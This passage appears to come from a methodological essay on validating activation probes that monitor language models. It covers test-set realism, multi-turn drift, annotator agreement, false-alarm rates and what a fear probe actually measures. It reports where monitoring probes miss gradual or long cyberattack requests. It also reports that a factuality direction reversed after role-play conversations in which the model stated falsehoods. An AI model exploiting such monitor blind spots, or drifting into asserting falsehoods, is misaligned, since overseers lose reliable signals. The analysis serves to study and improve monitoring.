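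The test sets were also easier than everyday conversations. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped every case rated 4 to 7 and every case where GPT-4o was unsure. A bank's probe would have to score ambiguous chats too, and some failures the researchers found by hand suggest how it could go wrong on them. The probe they tested rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when the request came after one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The fear probe could fail in similar ways on a customer who asks about an "emergency card", or who mentions a theft at the end of a routine query.

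In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) show more directly how a probe performs over the course of a dialogue. They trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether one speaker had persuaded the other, using about 100 dialogues per class written by GPT-4o. They tested it on synthetic dialogues and on human conversations in which one person tried to persuade the other to donate to charity. After each turn, they applied the probe to the conversation so far and compared its score with the final outcome.

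On the synthetic dialogues, the AUROC was perfect at the second-to-last turn, because those dialogues go straight to the point and end with a clear answer. The conversations between people averaged 20 turns, with small talk at the start and goodbyes at the end. There the AUROC peaked in the middle and was lower near the end. The complete conversations included everything said up to the middle, so the later turns must have made the reading worse. In one example, the score fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose at turns 19 and 20, where the speakers wished each other a nice day. Prompting the same model to judge the conversation produced a peak at about the same turn, which suggests that the endings are uninformative for other methods too.

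A builder who had tested only on synthetic dialogues would have read the score near the end, which is the wrong place in real ones. Customers also tend to close a chat politely, so a fear score at the last turn could be low because the customer wrote "thanks, bye", even if the missing money never turned up.

Most of the human conversations ended in a donation, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more unsuccessful ones. The unsuccessful group then contained more machine-written text than the successful group, so a probe that only distinguished human from machine writing would have had an AUROC above 0.5. The rise and fall over the turns is harder to explain this way, but results on the human-written conversations alone would be more convincing. A bank would create the same confound if it had too few chats from frightened customers and used a model to write more.

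### Long inputs and intentions that emerge slowly

Probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had the largest drops in performance on realistic inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts surrounded such a request with program code, and harmless prompts built the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed and the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flagged.

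| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
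| Highest score over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens is the closest of these to an averaged emotion score. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 1/9,000 of the mean, so this probe almost never flagged a long prompt, harmful or not. The probe that takes the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. These conversations share many words with attacks, and a few such words close together can be enough to trigger a flag.

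The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It missed 88% of the long attacks when its training data had only shorter prompts, and 1.3% after training on long ones. The activations must therefore have contained the information, but the original probe used it in a way that failed on long inputs. If a fear probe fails on chats, the builder can run the same check by fitting a new probe to some labelled chats and testing it on others. If the new probe works, the stories were the wrong reference set. If it fails too, the builder may have chosen the wrong layer or position, or the labels may be unreliable.

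Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on shorter ones, so Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes a weighted average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest. Even without long prompts in its training data, it did nearly as well on long attacks. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although it was trained on some multi-turn conversations, possibly because the malicious intent is spread over several turns and no ten-token window contains enough of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole text, missed half as many multi-turn attacks but flagged more of the harmless conversations.

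The false-alarm rates on multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 harmless conversations, so 11.5% would be seven of them. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, so the mean probe's 99% miss rate could mean either that it no longer ranked long attacks above harmless prompts or that all of its scores had fallen below the threshold. An AUROC for the long prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

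A support chat of 3,000 tokens is much shorter than these prompts, so the results on long inputs exaggerate the bank's problem. The multi-turn results are more relevant, because a chat in which a customer grows worried over eight turns without ever writing a frightened sentence resembles a conversation that gradually becomes malicious.

### What the fifty highest-scoring transcripts leave out

The most realistic published material for emotion probes is a set of more than 6,000 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant's turns. Sofroniew and colleagues ranked the transcripts by each probe's mean score on those turns and examined the top fifty for each probe. In one case, a user asks for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game with chance-based mechanics. The anger score rose during the model's reasoning about the harm to those players and was lower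 in the refusal that followed. In a long coding session, the "desperate" score rose when the model wrote that it had already used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

These cases show that the probes respond to recognizable situations outside the stories. The transcripts aren't entirely natural, because they come from evaluations, and an automated auditing agent produced the ones in the case studies. The assistant's turns are on-policy, but the transcripts don't show how the probes would score conversations with ordinary customers.

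Reading the top of a ranking also leaves most of the ranking untested. Suppose that 300 of 6,000 chats are frightened, and 48 of the top fifty are among them. With one probe, the other 252 frightened chats might come directly after the top fifty, for an AUROC above 0.99. With another probe, they might be scattered at random through the remaining 5,950. The AUROC would then be

$$\frac{48}{300} \times 1 + \frac{252}{300} \times 0.5 = 0.58,$$

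if we ignore the two calm chats near the top. Both probes would give equally convincing lists of fifty. The second would miss most of the frightened chats, and a score in the middle of its range would mean almost nothing.

The earlier search through natural documents and chats has the same limit. This kind of search can expose a bad probe, as it did with the fifteen-emotion classifier, but if a probe passes, we only know that its highest scores are meaningful.

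To estimate what a probe misses, someone has to read low-scoring chats too. The bank could divide 6,000 chats into three bands by score and read a random sample from each. The counts below are invented.

| Score band | Chats in band | Chats read | Frightened among those read | Estimated frightened in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 60 | 30 | 27 | 54 |
| Next 9% | 540 | 60 | 12 | 108 |
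| Lowest 90% | 5,400 | 100 | 2 | 108 |

The estimated total is 270 frightened chats, so a threshold that flags the top 60 chats would catch 20% of them, and one that flags the top 600 would catch 60%. The largest uncertainty is in the lowest band, where finding 2 frightened chats out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, or 13 to 380 chats. Most of the reading should therefore go into this band, even though frightened chats are rarest there, rather than into the top fifty chats.

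The readers shouldn't know the scores. Someone who knows that a chat ranks highly for "angry" will more easily see anger in a firm refusal. Mixing the top fifty chats with fifty random ones and hiding the probe's name would show how much of the apparent fit comes from the readers' expectations.

### Labels that people can agree on

All of these tests need labels, and existing labels are rarely suitable. The German plays are dialogue labeled for emotion, and most of the models in Reichman and colleagues' study identified the emotion in 43 to 45% of the passages. But stage characters probably state their feelings more openly than bank customers do. The charity conversations are labeled for personality, persuasion strategy and donations, which would not help with a fear probe. The bank will probably have to label some of its own chats.

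The instructions to annotators should match what the probe measures. They need to specify whether to label the customer's fear or the assistant's, and whether danger counts when the customer sounds calm. Annotators should also see the chat only up to the turn they are labelling, because the model has no access to later turns when it processes that one. An annotator who has already read about a theft in turn nine may see fear in an innocent question in turn two.

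People often disagree about emotion, as the labellers of the robot-dog recordings did. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each of two annotators marks 50 of 1,000 turns as frightened, and 25 of those turns are the same. They agree on 95% of all turns, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47.

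Errors in the labels limit how well even a perfect probe can appear to do. If a share $a$ of the positive labels and a share $b$ of the negative labels are wrong, and the errors are random, a perfect probe has an expected AUROC of

$$1 - \frac{a + b}{2}.$$

Suppose the second annotator in the example was right every time. Half of the first annotator's 50 positive labels would then be wrong, along with 25 of the 950 negative ones. A perfect probe would reach an AUROC of only 0.74 when measured against the first annotator's labels. This ceiling is rough because real errors cluster on borderline turns, where a probe with finely graded scores loses less. Still, a bank that measures an AUROC of 0.72 should check how well its annotators agree before it attributes the low score to the probe. Using the majority label from three or more annotators raises the ceiling.

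Agreement between a language model's labels and people's can vary widely from one question to another, even on similar material. When Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the two, kappa was 0.80 for whether the persuasion succeeded, but 0.33 for whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. For the second task, they therefore measured how closely the probe's output matched GPT-4's. That shows whether the probe can replace a more expensive model, but the two could agree and both be wrong.

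Using one model to label both the training and the test data can hide errors for a similar reason. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o for both, so if a probe had learned GPT-4o's mistakes, the test would have marked them as correct. They also labelled some of the cases by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o, sometimes higher than the agreement between two people, so the problem is less likely to be serious for high-stakes situations. That may not be true for emotions, so a few hundred human labels in the test set would be a sensible precaution.

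The donations don't depend on anyone's opinion, because they are records of what people did. Banks have comparable records, such as whether a customer blocked a card or called the fraud line after the chat. But each record applies to a whole chat rather than to a single turn, and calm customers block their cards too, so these records can supplement annotators' labels but not replace them.

### How many alarms are right

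Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as those of McKenzie and colleagues did, but positive cases may be rare in real traffic. Suppose that 1% of chats express fear, and that the probe detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 chats, it would flag 80 of the 100 that express fear and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so about 14% of its 575 flags would be correct.

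In general, with a prevalence $\pi$, a detection rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

| Frightened chats | 80% detected, 5% false alarms | 43% detected, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 64% | 83% |
| 1% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% |

The last column uses the rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured at their strict threshold. A probe that scores almost perfectly on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms in use. When positive cases are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If 1% of chats express fear, detecting all of them instead of 80% would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% would raise that share to about half. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave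 false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing their thresholds.

A false-alarm rate should also count the unit that triggers the alarm. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of calm turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 40% of calm chats with ten customer turns. Keeping the rate per chat at 5% would require about 0.5% per turn. Errors within a chat are probably correlated, which would make the real figure lower than 40%, so the bank should measure the rate on whole chats.

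Testing also takes a lot of reading when cases are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 50 frightened chats by random sampling means reading about 5,000. Searching with the probe itself would take less reading, but a test set made up only of chats it scored highly would leave out the frightened chats it missed. The sampling by score bands described above avoids this problem because it includes low-scoring chats and weights each band by its size.

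Many uses can tolerate false alarms if a second reader checks them. If a language model reads the 575 flagged chats, keeps 90% of those from frightened customers and wrongly keeps 10% of the others, about 122 chats remain, and 59% of them are from frightened customers. This assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify a pasted scam email as a message from a frightened customer, the second reading will remove fewer false alarms.

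The choice of chats for a second reading depends on how common frightened customers are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median score to a language model, because those are the most doubtful in a balanced test set. When only 1% of chats come from frightened customers, the chat with the median score is almost certainly calm, and the doubtful ones score near the top. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds and sent only the prompts that scored between them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts sent to Gemini, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The bank would have to set both thresholds on chats with a realistic share of frightened customers, because thresholds chosen on a balanced set would send the wrong chats for a second reading.

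## Checking whether the probe's meaning shifts during a conversation

Suppose the bank's fear score climbs over a twenty-turn chat. The customer may have become more frightened, which would be a change of state. Or the earlier turns may have changed how the model represents later text, so that the same sentence would score higher at turn twenty than at turn one. That would be a change of meaning, because the same score would no longer indicate the same amount of fear.

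The distinction matters to anyone who follows scores from turn to turn. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a chat interface that updates six trait scores, such as empathy and sycophancy, after every message. In an experiment with 246 participants, this interface helped people anticipate and judge the chatbot's behaviour better than a static display did. Someone reading such a display will naturally assume a score means the same thing throughout the chat.

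Write $s_0(x)$ for the score that a text $x$ would get at the start of a conversation, and $s_t(x)$ for its score at turn $t$. A simple description of a change of meaning is

$$s_t(x) = \alpha_t + \beta_t \, s_0(x).$$

If the meaning is stable, $\alpha_t = 0$ and $\beta_t = 1$. A positive $\alpha_t$ raises every score by the same amount. A $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 brings the scores of frightened and calm text closer together, and a negative $\beta_t$ reverses their order. The analyst can't determine either number from the chat's own scores, because those scores would also rise if the customer became more frightened. The analyst needs texts whose content stays fixed. Factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, are convenient because their correct answers don't change during the conversation.

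### When true and false answers swap sides

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such questions in January 2026 to test a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each so that the opposite answer became true. "Yes" was right as often as "No", so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting one of the words. The researchers filled in each answer in turn, so the activations on the answers show how Gemma represents both, including the one it would not have chosen.

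They fitted a logistic regression on general questions with no earlier conversation in the context. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be its score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before the conversion to a probability. For questions $q_i$ with factual answers $a_i^+$ and non-factual answers $a_i^-$, the margin score is

$$M = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

For example, suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 when the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores −1 when the question is whether Gemma is a large language model. The correct answers score higher by 5 and 3, so the margin is $5 + 3 = 8$. If these differences later become −4 and 1, the margin is −3, although the correct answer to the second question still scores higher. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the margin, so the margin depends on $\beta_t$ but not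 on $\alpha_t$.

The first test used a short "opposite day" prompt. The user asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question, and two sample exchanges with wrong answers follow. The separation between factual and non-factual answers weakened after the first exchange and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had captured the behaviour the model took to be correct, which is hard to separate from factual accuracy in ordinary use because training normally rewards factual answers. They refitted the direction on data that included opposite-day versions of the general questions, still labelled by the facts. A direction that reversed whenever the user asked for wrong answers would now fit the data badly.

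They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness, and the other was a role-play about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The refitted direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed for questions on each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often Gemma gave the factual answer.

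| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A monitor that relied on this direction to catch false statements would have failed just when the model started making them. But the evidence comes from few conversations, and the percentages are consistent with topic sets of only about 20 questions each. In the consciousness conversation, the scores for all answers also drifted somewhat toward "non-factual". This drift doesn't show up in the margin, but it would affect anyone who used a fixed threshold.

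### Which conversations cause a reversal

The reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the assistant's turns. When Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's turns from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the result was similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

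The researchers also added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. This reversed much of the change in the margin for chakra questions, but not all of it. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after the model wrote science fiction, at a user's request, about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious.

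The reversals appeared at about the depth where factuality first became reliably readable, around layers 24 to 26, and persisted through the later layers. They were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version, which may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but its answers about consciousness were close to guessing even without a conversation, so it was unsuitable for the longer tests. An unsupervised method of finding the direction did no better, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

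The effect of steering could also change during a conversation. In an empty context, steering along one direction pushed Gemma toward answering "Yes", but after the chakras conversation it pushed Gemma toward "No" on chakra questions. Its effect on consciousness questions stayed much the same.

### What the reversal could mean

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model takes on a role and represents whatever fits that role as factual. This would explain the swings in the argument, the partial recovery after the criticism and the weak effect of stories. But the stories and the conversations differed in wording as well as framing. A cleaner test would use the same conversation about consciousness twice, once as the model's own turns and once as a transcript of two strangers in a novel. If only the first version caused a reversal, the role would be responsible.

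However, playing a role doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical people such as Darwin. They applied a truth probe to false statements the person would have believed, such as one about the aether once thought to carry light, and to false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The model identified itself as the character in every test, but the falsehoods the person would have believed moved only slightly toward "true" relative to the others. The statements were in the user's turn, but results were similar when they were in the model's.

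The persona prompts mostly described who the character was, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' conversations stayed on the disputed topic for several turns. The model's representation of a claim may change only after it has produced arguments for that claim. One could test this by having "Darwin" defend the aether for ten turns and then repeating the measurement.

A second explanation is that the direction always tracked the answer expected at that point. The refit on opposite-day examples rules out only the simplest version of this, because a direction could be unaffected by an explicit request for wrong answers and still track what a character would sincerely say. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from expectation by telling models to pretend to be dishonest. The paper counted true statements as lies, since the user had asked for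 false ones. A probe that tracked only truth should therefore have had an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only expectation an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements reached about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it worked well on every one, including this one. They labeled this dataset according to what was expected, whereas Lampinen and colleagues labeled theirs according to the facts. The activations therefore seem to contain information about both, and the training examples determine which a probe picks up. A researcher could test the second explanation further by training a probe on several kinds of request for false answers and testing it on a kind it hasn't seen.

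A probe's score can also stop tracking truth in less dramatic conversations. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a short factual question was correct, then kept the probe fixed. When the user only asked the model to answer again, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the answer stayed wrong. It also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when the model switched from right to wrong. A general rise in scores at the second turn might explain some of the increases, but not the falls. Tran concludes that the score correlates with how firmly an answer persists. The pattern did not replicate on new questions in four other models, so it may be limited to a few models.

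The third explanation is that the conversation changes the direction that represents truth. The stable margin for general questions is evidence against a change across all topics, but the direction might still have changed for one topic. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such changes in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations before a true and a false completion, with and without a passage of context. The two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in middle layers, but the angle never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. However, irrelevant text generally produced an even larger angle in the two smaller models, so a change in direction doesn't show that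 the model has revised what it treats as true.

Refitting the probe late in the conversation would help distinguish this explanation from the others. If the new direction for topic questions is roughly the negative of the old one, the answers have swapped places along the same axis, as they would if the model had taken on a role. If the new direction is nearly perpendicular to the old one and still classifies new questions correctly, the information has moved to another direction. This test needs far more than 20 topic questions, because a classifier with thousands of dimensions can separate so few perfectly by chance.

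A refitted probe can give different results from the original. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained characters into the weights of Llama 3.3 70B. The truth direction refitted after this training had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original. Modern truths that a character would have rejected scored somewhat lower on the refitted probe, but the original probe did not show the same drop. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so the truth direction might rotate less during one.

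### A score that changes because the user did

Some changes in a probe's score are correct because the thing it measures has changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small forum project, trained a probe on Llama-3.2 3B to tell whether a user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. The test conversations switched users after two messages. In one, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs goes to bed, and his mother takes over. When the new user announced the switch, the probe's prediction changed to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the change took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age.

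Here the fact itself changed, and the score moved to the correct category out of four. That would be unlikely if the directions had lost their meaning. The evidence covers only 48 conversations of each kind. The count also stopped as soon as the probe gave the new age group, so a brief fluctuation could have been counted as an update. Conversations without a switch would show how often that happens.

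### Whether the result applies to fear

Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and, with the opposite-day prompt, ethics. No published study seems to have run the equivalent test on an emotion probe. Their result would carry over to emotion only if the same passage scored differently late in a chat, even though a careful reader would judge its emotion to be the same. The gap between the scores of frightened and calm passages would also have to change, because the chat could shift every score by the same amount without affecting how well the probe separates them.

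There is some reason to expect an emotion probe's meaning to shift during a conversation. Story-based probes mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, which depends on the part the model is playing. Developers also train assistants to sound calm and kind, so a direction for "calm" may partly represent the tone expected of an assistant, much as the factuality direction may have represented the expected answer. But training rewards a single correct answer to a factual question, and fear has no equivalent, so a complete reversal seems less likely.

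Emotion is also harder to test, because earlier turns can legitimately change what emotion a sentence expresses. The happiness score for an anniversary party depended on the state of the marriage, as it should. A high fear score is also correct on turns where an assistant plays a frightened character. A test of whether the probe's meaning has shifted therefore needs passages whose emotion the earlier turns should not change.

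### Checking with anchor sentences

Anchor sentences are fixed passages that the analyst inserts at several points in a conversation to see whether the probe's scores for them change. For a fear probe, they should come in pairs that differ in fear but not in subject. One might describe a stranger hiding in a cellar, shaking, while someone breaks down the door, and the other a stranger tidying the cellar, humming, while someone repairs the door. Each passage should supply its own context and involve nobody from the conversation.

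Some pairs should be close to the chat's topic. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, asked 22 models simple questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" and found no drift in 21 of them. On questions that invite a personal answer, 17 of 23 models shifted noticeably. The benchmark tested replies rather than activations, but its results match the stability of the general questions in Gemma. A bank with only cellar anchors could miss a shift that affects passages about fraud. People who have read the chat should confirm that it doesn't change how frightened each fraud anchor sounds.

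The bank can run the check on stored chats. At turns 1, 5, 10 and 20, it copies the chat so far, adds one anchor as a user message, records the probe's score and discards the copy. Using a separate copy for each anchor prevents the anchors from influencing each other or the rest of the chat. Each reading should use the same token position and message format, since speaker and token also affect scores. An anchor may still distort the score by changing the subject, just as a sudden factual question might have changed Gemma's role.

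The bank should repeat the readings after neutral chats of the same length. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which padding a prompt without adapting it to the task changed the activations and made probes transfer less well. If the anchors move as much after neutral chats as after chats about fraud, the likely cause is length or format. If they move only after chats about fraud, the cause is probably the content.

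Suppose frightened anchors average 0.10 at the start and calm ones 0.02. The invented results below show four possible outcomes by turn twenty. The relative gap, which estimates $\beta_t$, is the difference between the two averages divided by its starting value of 0.08.

| Frightened anchors | Calm anchors | Relative gap | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | Use the scores as they are |
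| 0.16 | 0.08 | 1 | Re-centre by subtracting 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Refit |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.75 | Refit, and don't use the old scores |

In the second row, a customer's turn that scores 0.09 is equivalent to one that scores 0.03 at the start of the conversation, which is close to calm. Without the correction, the customer would seem frightened. In the third row, the analyst could undo the change by computing $(s_t - \alpha_t)/\beta_t$, but dividing by 0.25 would also multiply the noise by four. One pair is too few to tell which row applies. If the relative gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, its average over 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.11.

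Re-centring removes only the part of a shift that all texts share. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that this part dominated in the early layers, while in later layers the rest of the shift spread over many directions. Anchor averages can therefore stay stable while individual passages change, so the bank should also be used to check whether the anchors keep their order.

To refit the probe, the bank can place its reference stories after the openings of real chats, recompute the averages and compare the new direction with the old one. If the cosine between the two directions is below the split-half agreement of either set, that suggests a real rotation. The bank can then use separate directions for early and late turns, or fit one direction to both sets of examples. The factuality direction reversed on new conversations even after its refit, so the bank has to repeat the anchor check on chats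 that weren't used in the refit.

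## Finding out what the score measures

Even if the bank's fear score passes the anchor check, so that a frightened passage scores the same at turn twenty as at turn one, it could be measuring something other than fear. When a customer pastes in a scam email, the "afraid" score could be high because of the threatening words in the email, the subject of fraud, or the warning that the model is about to write. A high AUROC on support chats doesn't show that the score measures fear, because fear, danger and threatening words usually occur together in those chats.

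### Eight explanations for a high "afraid" score

To separate things that normally occur together, each test changes one of them and keeps the others as constant as possible. The explanations in the table then predict different scores.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear words | Frightening scenes without fear vocabulary, and denials such as "I'm not afraid" | The scenes score low and the denials score high |
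| Topic | Frightened and relaxed messages about the same fraud case | Both score high |
| General negativity | Sad, angry and disgusted messages with no threat in them | They score about as high as frightened ones |
| Intensity | Messages from people who are overjoyed | They score about as high as frightened ones |
| Writing style | The same facts in breathless and in flat prose | The score follows the prose |
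| The user's fear | The same danger, described by a frightened user and by a calm one | The score follows the user's feelings |
| The reply being prepared | The same message after an instruction to comfort the user or to translate the text | The score follows the instruction |
| A danger the model has recognised | A safe and a dangerous dose of a drug, reported by an equally cheerful user | The score follows the dose |

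Several of these can be true of the same probe, and which ones are errors depends on what the probe is for. The bank wants to measure the customer's fear, so a score that follows the reply is a problem. A developer who monitors the assistant for signs of panic needs the score to follow the assistant instead of the user.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with a questionnaire for anxiety, because no single outcome defines anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that evidence for what a test measures has to come from a network of predictions about how its score should relate to other things. They also pointed out that a failed prediction is ambiguous. If a fear probe scores low on messages meant to be frightening, the probe may be bad, or the messages may be less frightening than their writer thought.

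### Scenes that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their probes on twelve messages that each evoked an emotion without naming it. Most probes still scored highest on the message meant for them, which is evidence against the explanation that they respond only to emotion words. However, messages about loss or threat tended to raise both the "sad" and "afraid" scores, and all twelve raised the "loving" score, which is consistent with the assistant's usual warmth.

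The message for "afraid", about a break-in, also leaves most of the other explanations open. It is negative and intense, describes a dangerous situation, comes from a user who is probably frightened, and calls for an urgent reply. With only one message per emotion, the test can't show whether the probe responds to fear or to the subject of break-ins. A stricter version would use several messages for each emotion and pair each subject with several emotions.

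Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran a test of that kind on six versions of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions through events and behaviour alone. In one, a woman's table is set for two, with a photograph and a small urn across from her seat. Each emotion appears in three subject areas, and each scene has a neutral counterpart. Trained probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.00 in nearly every model. They were less reliable at identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed. The AUROC for this was at least 0.999 on texts that name the emotion, but on the scenes it was 0.93 to 0.95 in the smallest models and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones.

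Keeman also tested whether the probe was detecting vivid writing. It gave 24 detailed but unemotional passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. This is good evidence that vivid writing does not explain this probe's scores.

The evidence against vocabulary as the explanation is weaker than it looks. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a larger set of 192 scenes for other researchers to use. In one scene, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the same fund has grown by four percent. The people and objects are the same, but the events differ and so need different words. A standard sentiment word list could tell the emotional scenes from the neutral ones. It found 441 strongly positive or negative words, and although none named an emotion, the common ones included "death"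 and "died". The probes in the earlier study reached their ceiling within the first 9 to 38% of the layers, where a model may have done little more than register the tone of individual words.

A word-count classifier trained on the same scenes would show how much these words reveal. Keeman's text-only tools were all ready-made. One of them, a small language model trained to label emotions in Reddit comments, labeled only 5.2% of the scenes correctly, compared with 82.5% of texts that name the emotion. It did worse than guessing because it gave most of its probability to "disgust". But people can recognize grief in the scene with the urn, and a current large language model probably can too, so the small model's low score is weak evidence that the text doesn't reveal the emotion.

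Keeman's most useful result for building a probe is about transfer. Probes trained on the scenes, which leave the emotion implicit, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on texts that name the emotion. Probes trained on those texts had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes. Training on the scenes gave the better result in every model, although the two sets also differ in who wrote them.

Keeman classifies the stories used to build the Claude probes as material that names the emotion, but the instructions for those stories prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The writer was told to convey the feeling through physical sensations, body language and tone of voice instead. Words such as "trembling" were still allowed, so a test of whether a probe depends on fear words should leave those out too.

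Denials also test whether a probe only detects emotion words. A word counter gives "I feel afraid" and "I don't feel afraid" the same score for fear, and a probe on the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives them roughly the same score. In the middle to late layers the scores differ, so a probe there responds to more than the presence of the word. However, Sofroniew and colleagues tested only simple denials, not harder cases such as "I'd be lying if I said I wasn't scared."

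Hollowell looked at the documents in which each emotion probe scored highest in Gemma 2 27B. The emotion's name appeared in 148 of these documents and was the highest-scoring token in only nine. The probes are therefore unlikely to be detecting only the name, but the name could still affect their scores. Nine in 148 is 6%, whereas a token picked at random from a 200-token document has a 0.5% chance of being the highest-scoring one. The name can also raise the scores of the tokens after it.

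### Whose fear is it?

Some tests compare messages that are almost identical. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages containing a number and changed only the number. In one, the user has taken Tylenol for back pain, at a dose that ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores, measured at the colon before the reply, changed with the dose. Vocabulary, topic and style can't explain this, since they are the same in every version. The scores could in principle be tracking the size of the number rather than the danger, so the test also needs a message in which a larger number is good news, such as the months of rent a user has saved.

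The cheerful message about Tylenol is more puzzling, because the "terrified" score rose with the dose while the model was still processing the words of a user who felt great. The difference between doses peaked at the colon before the reply.

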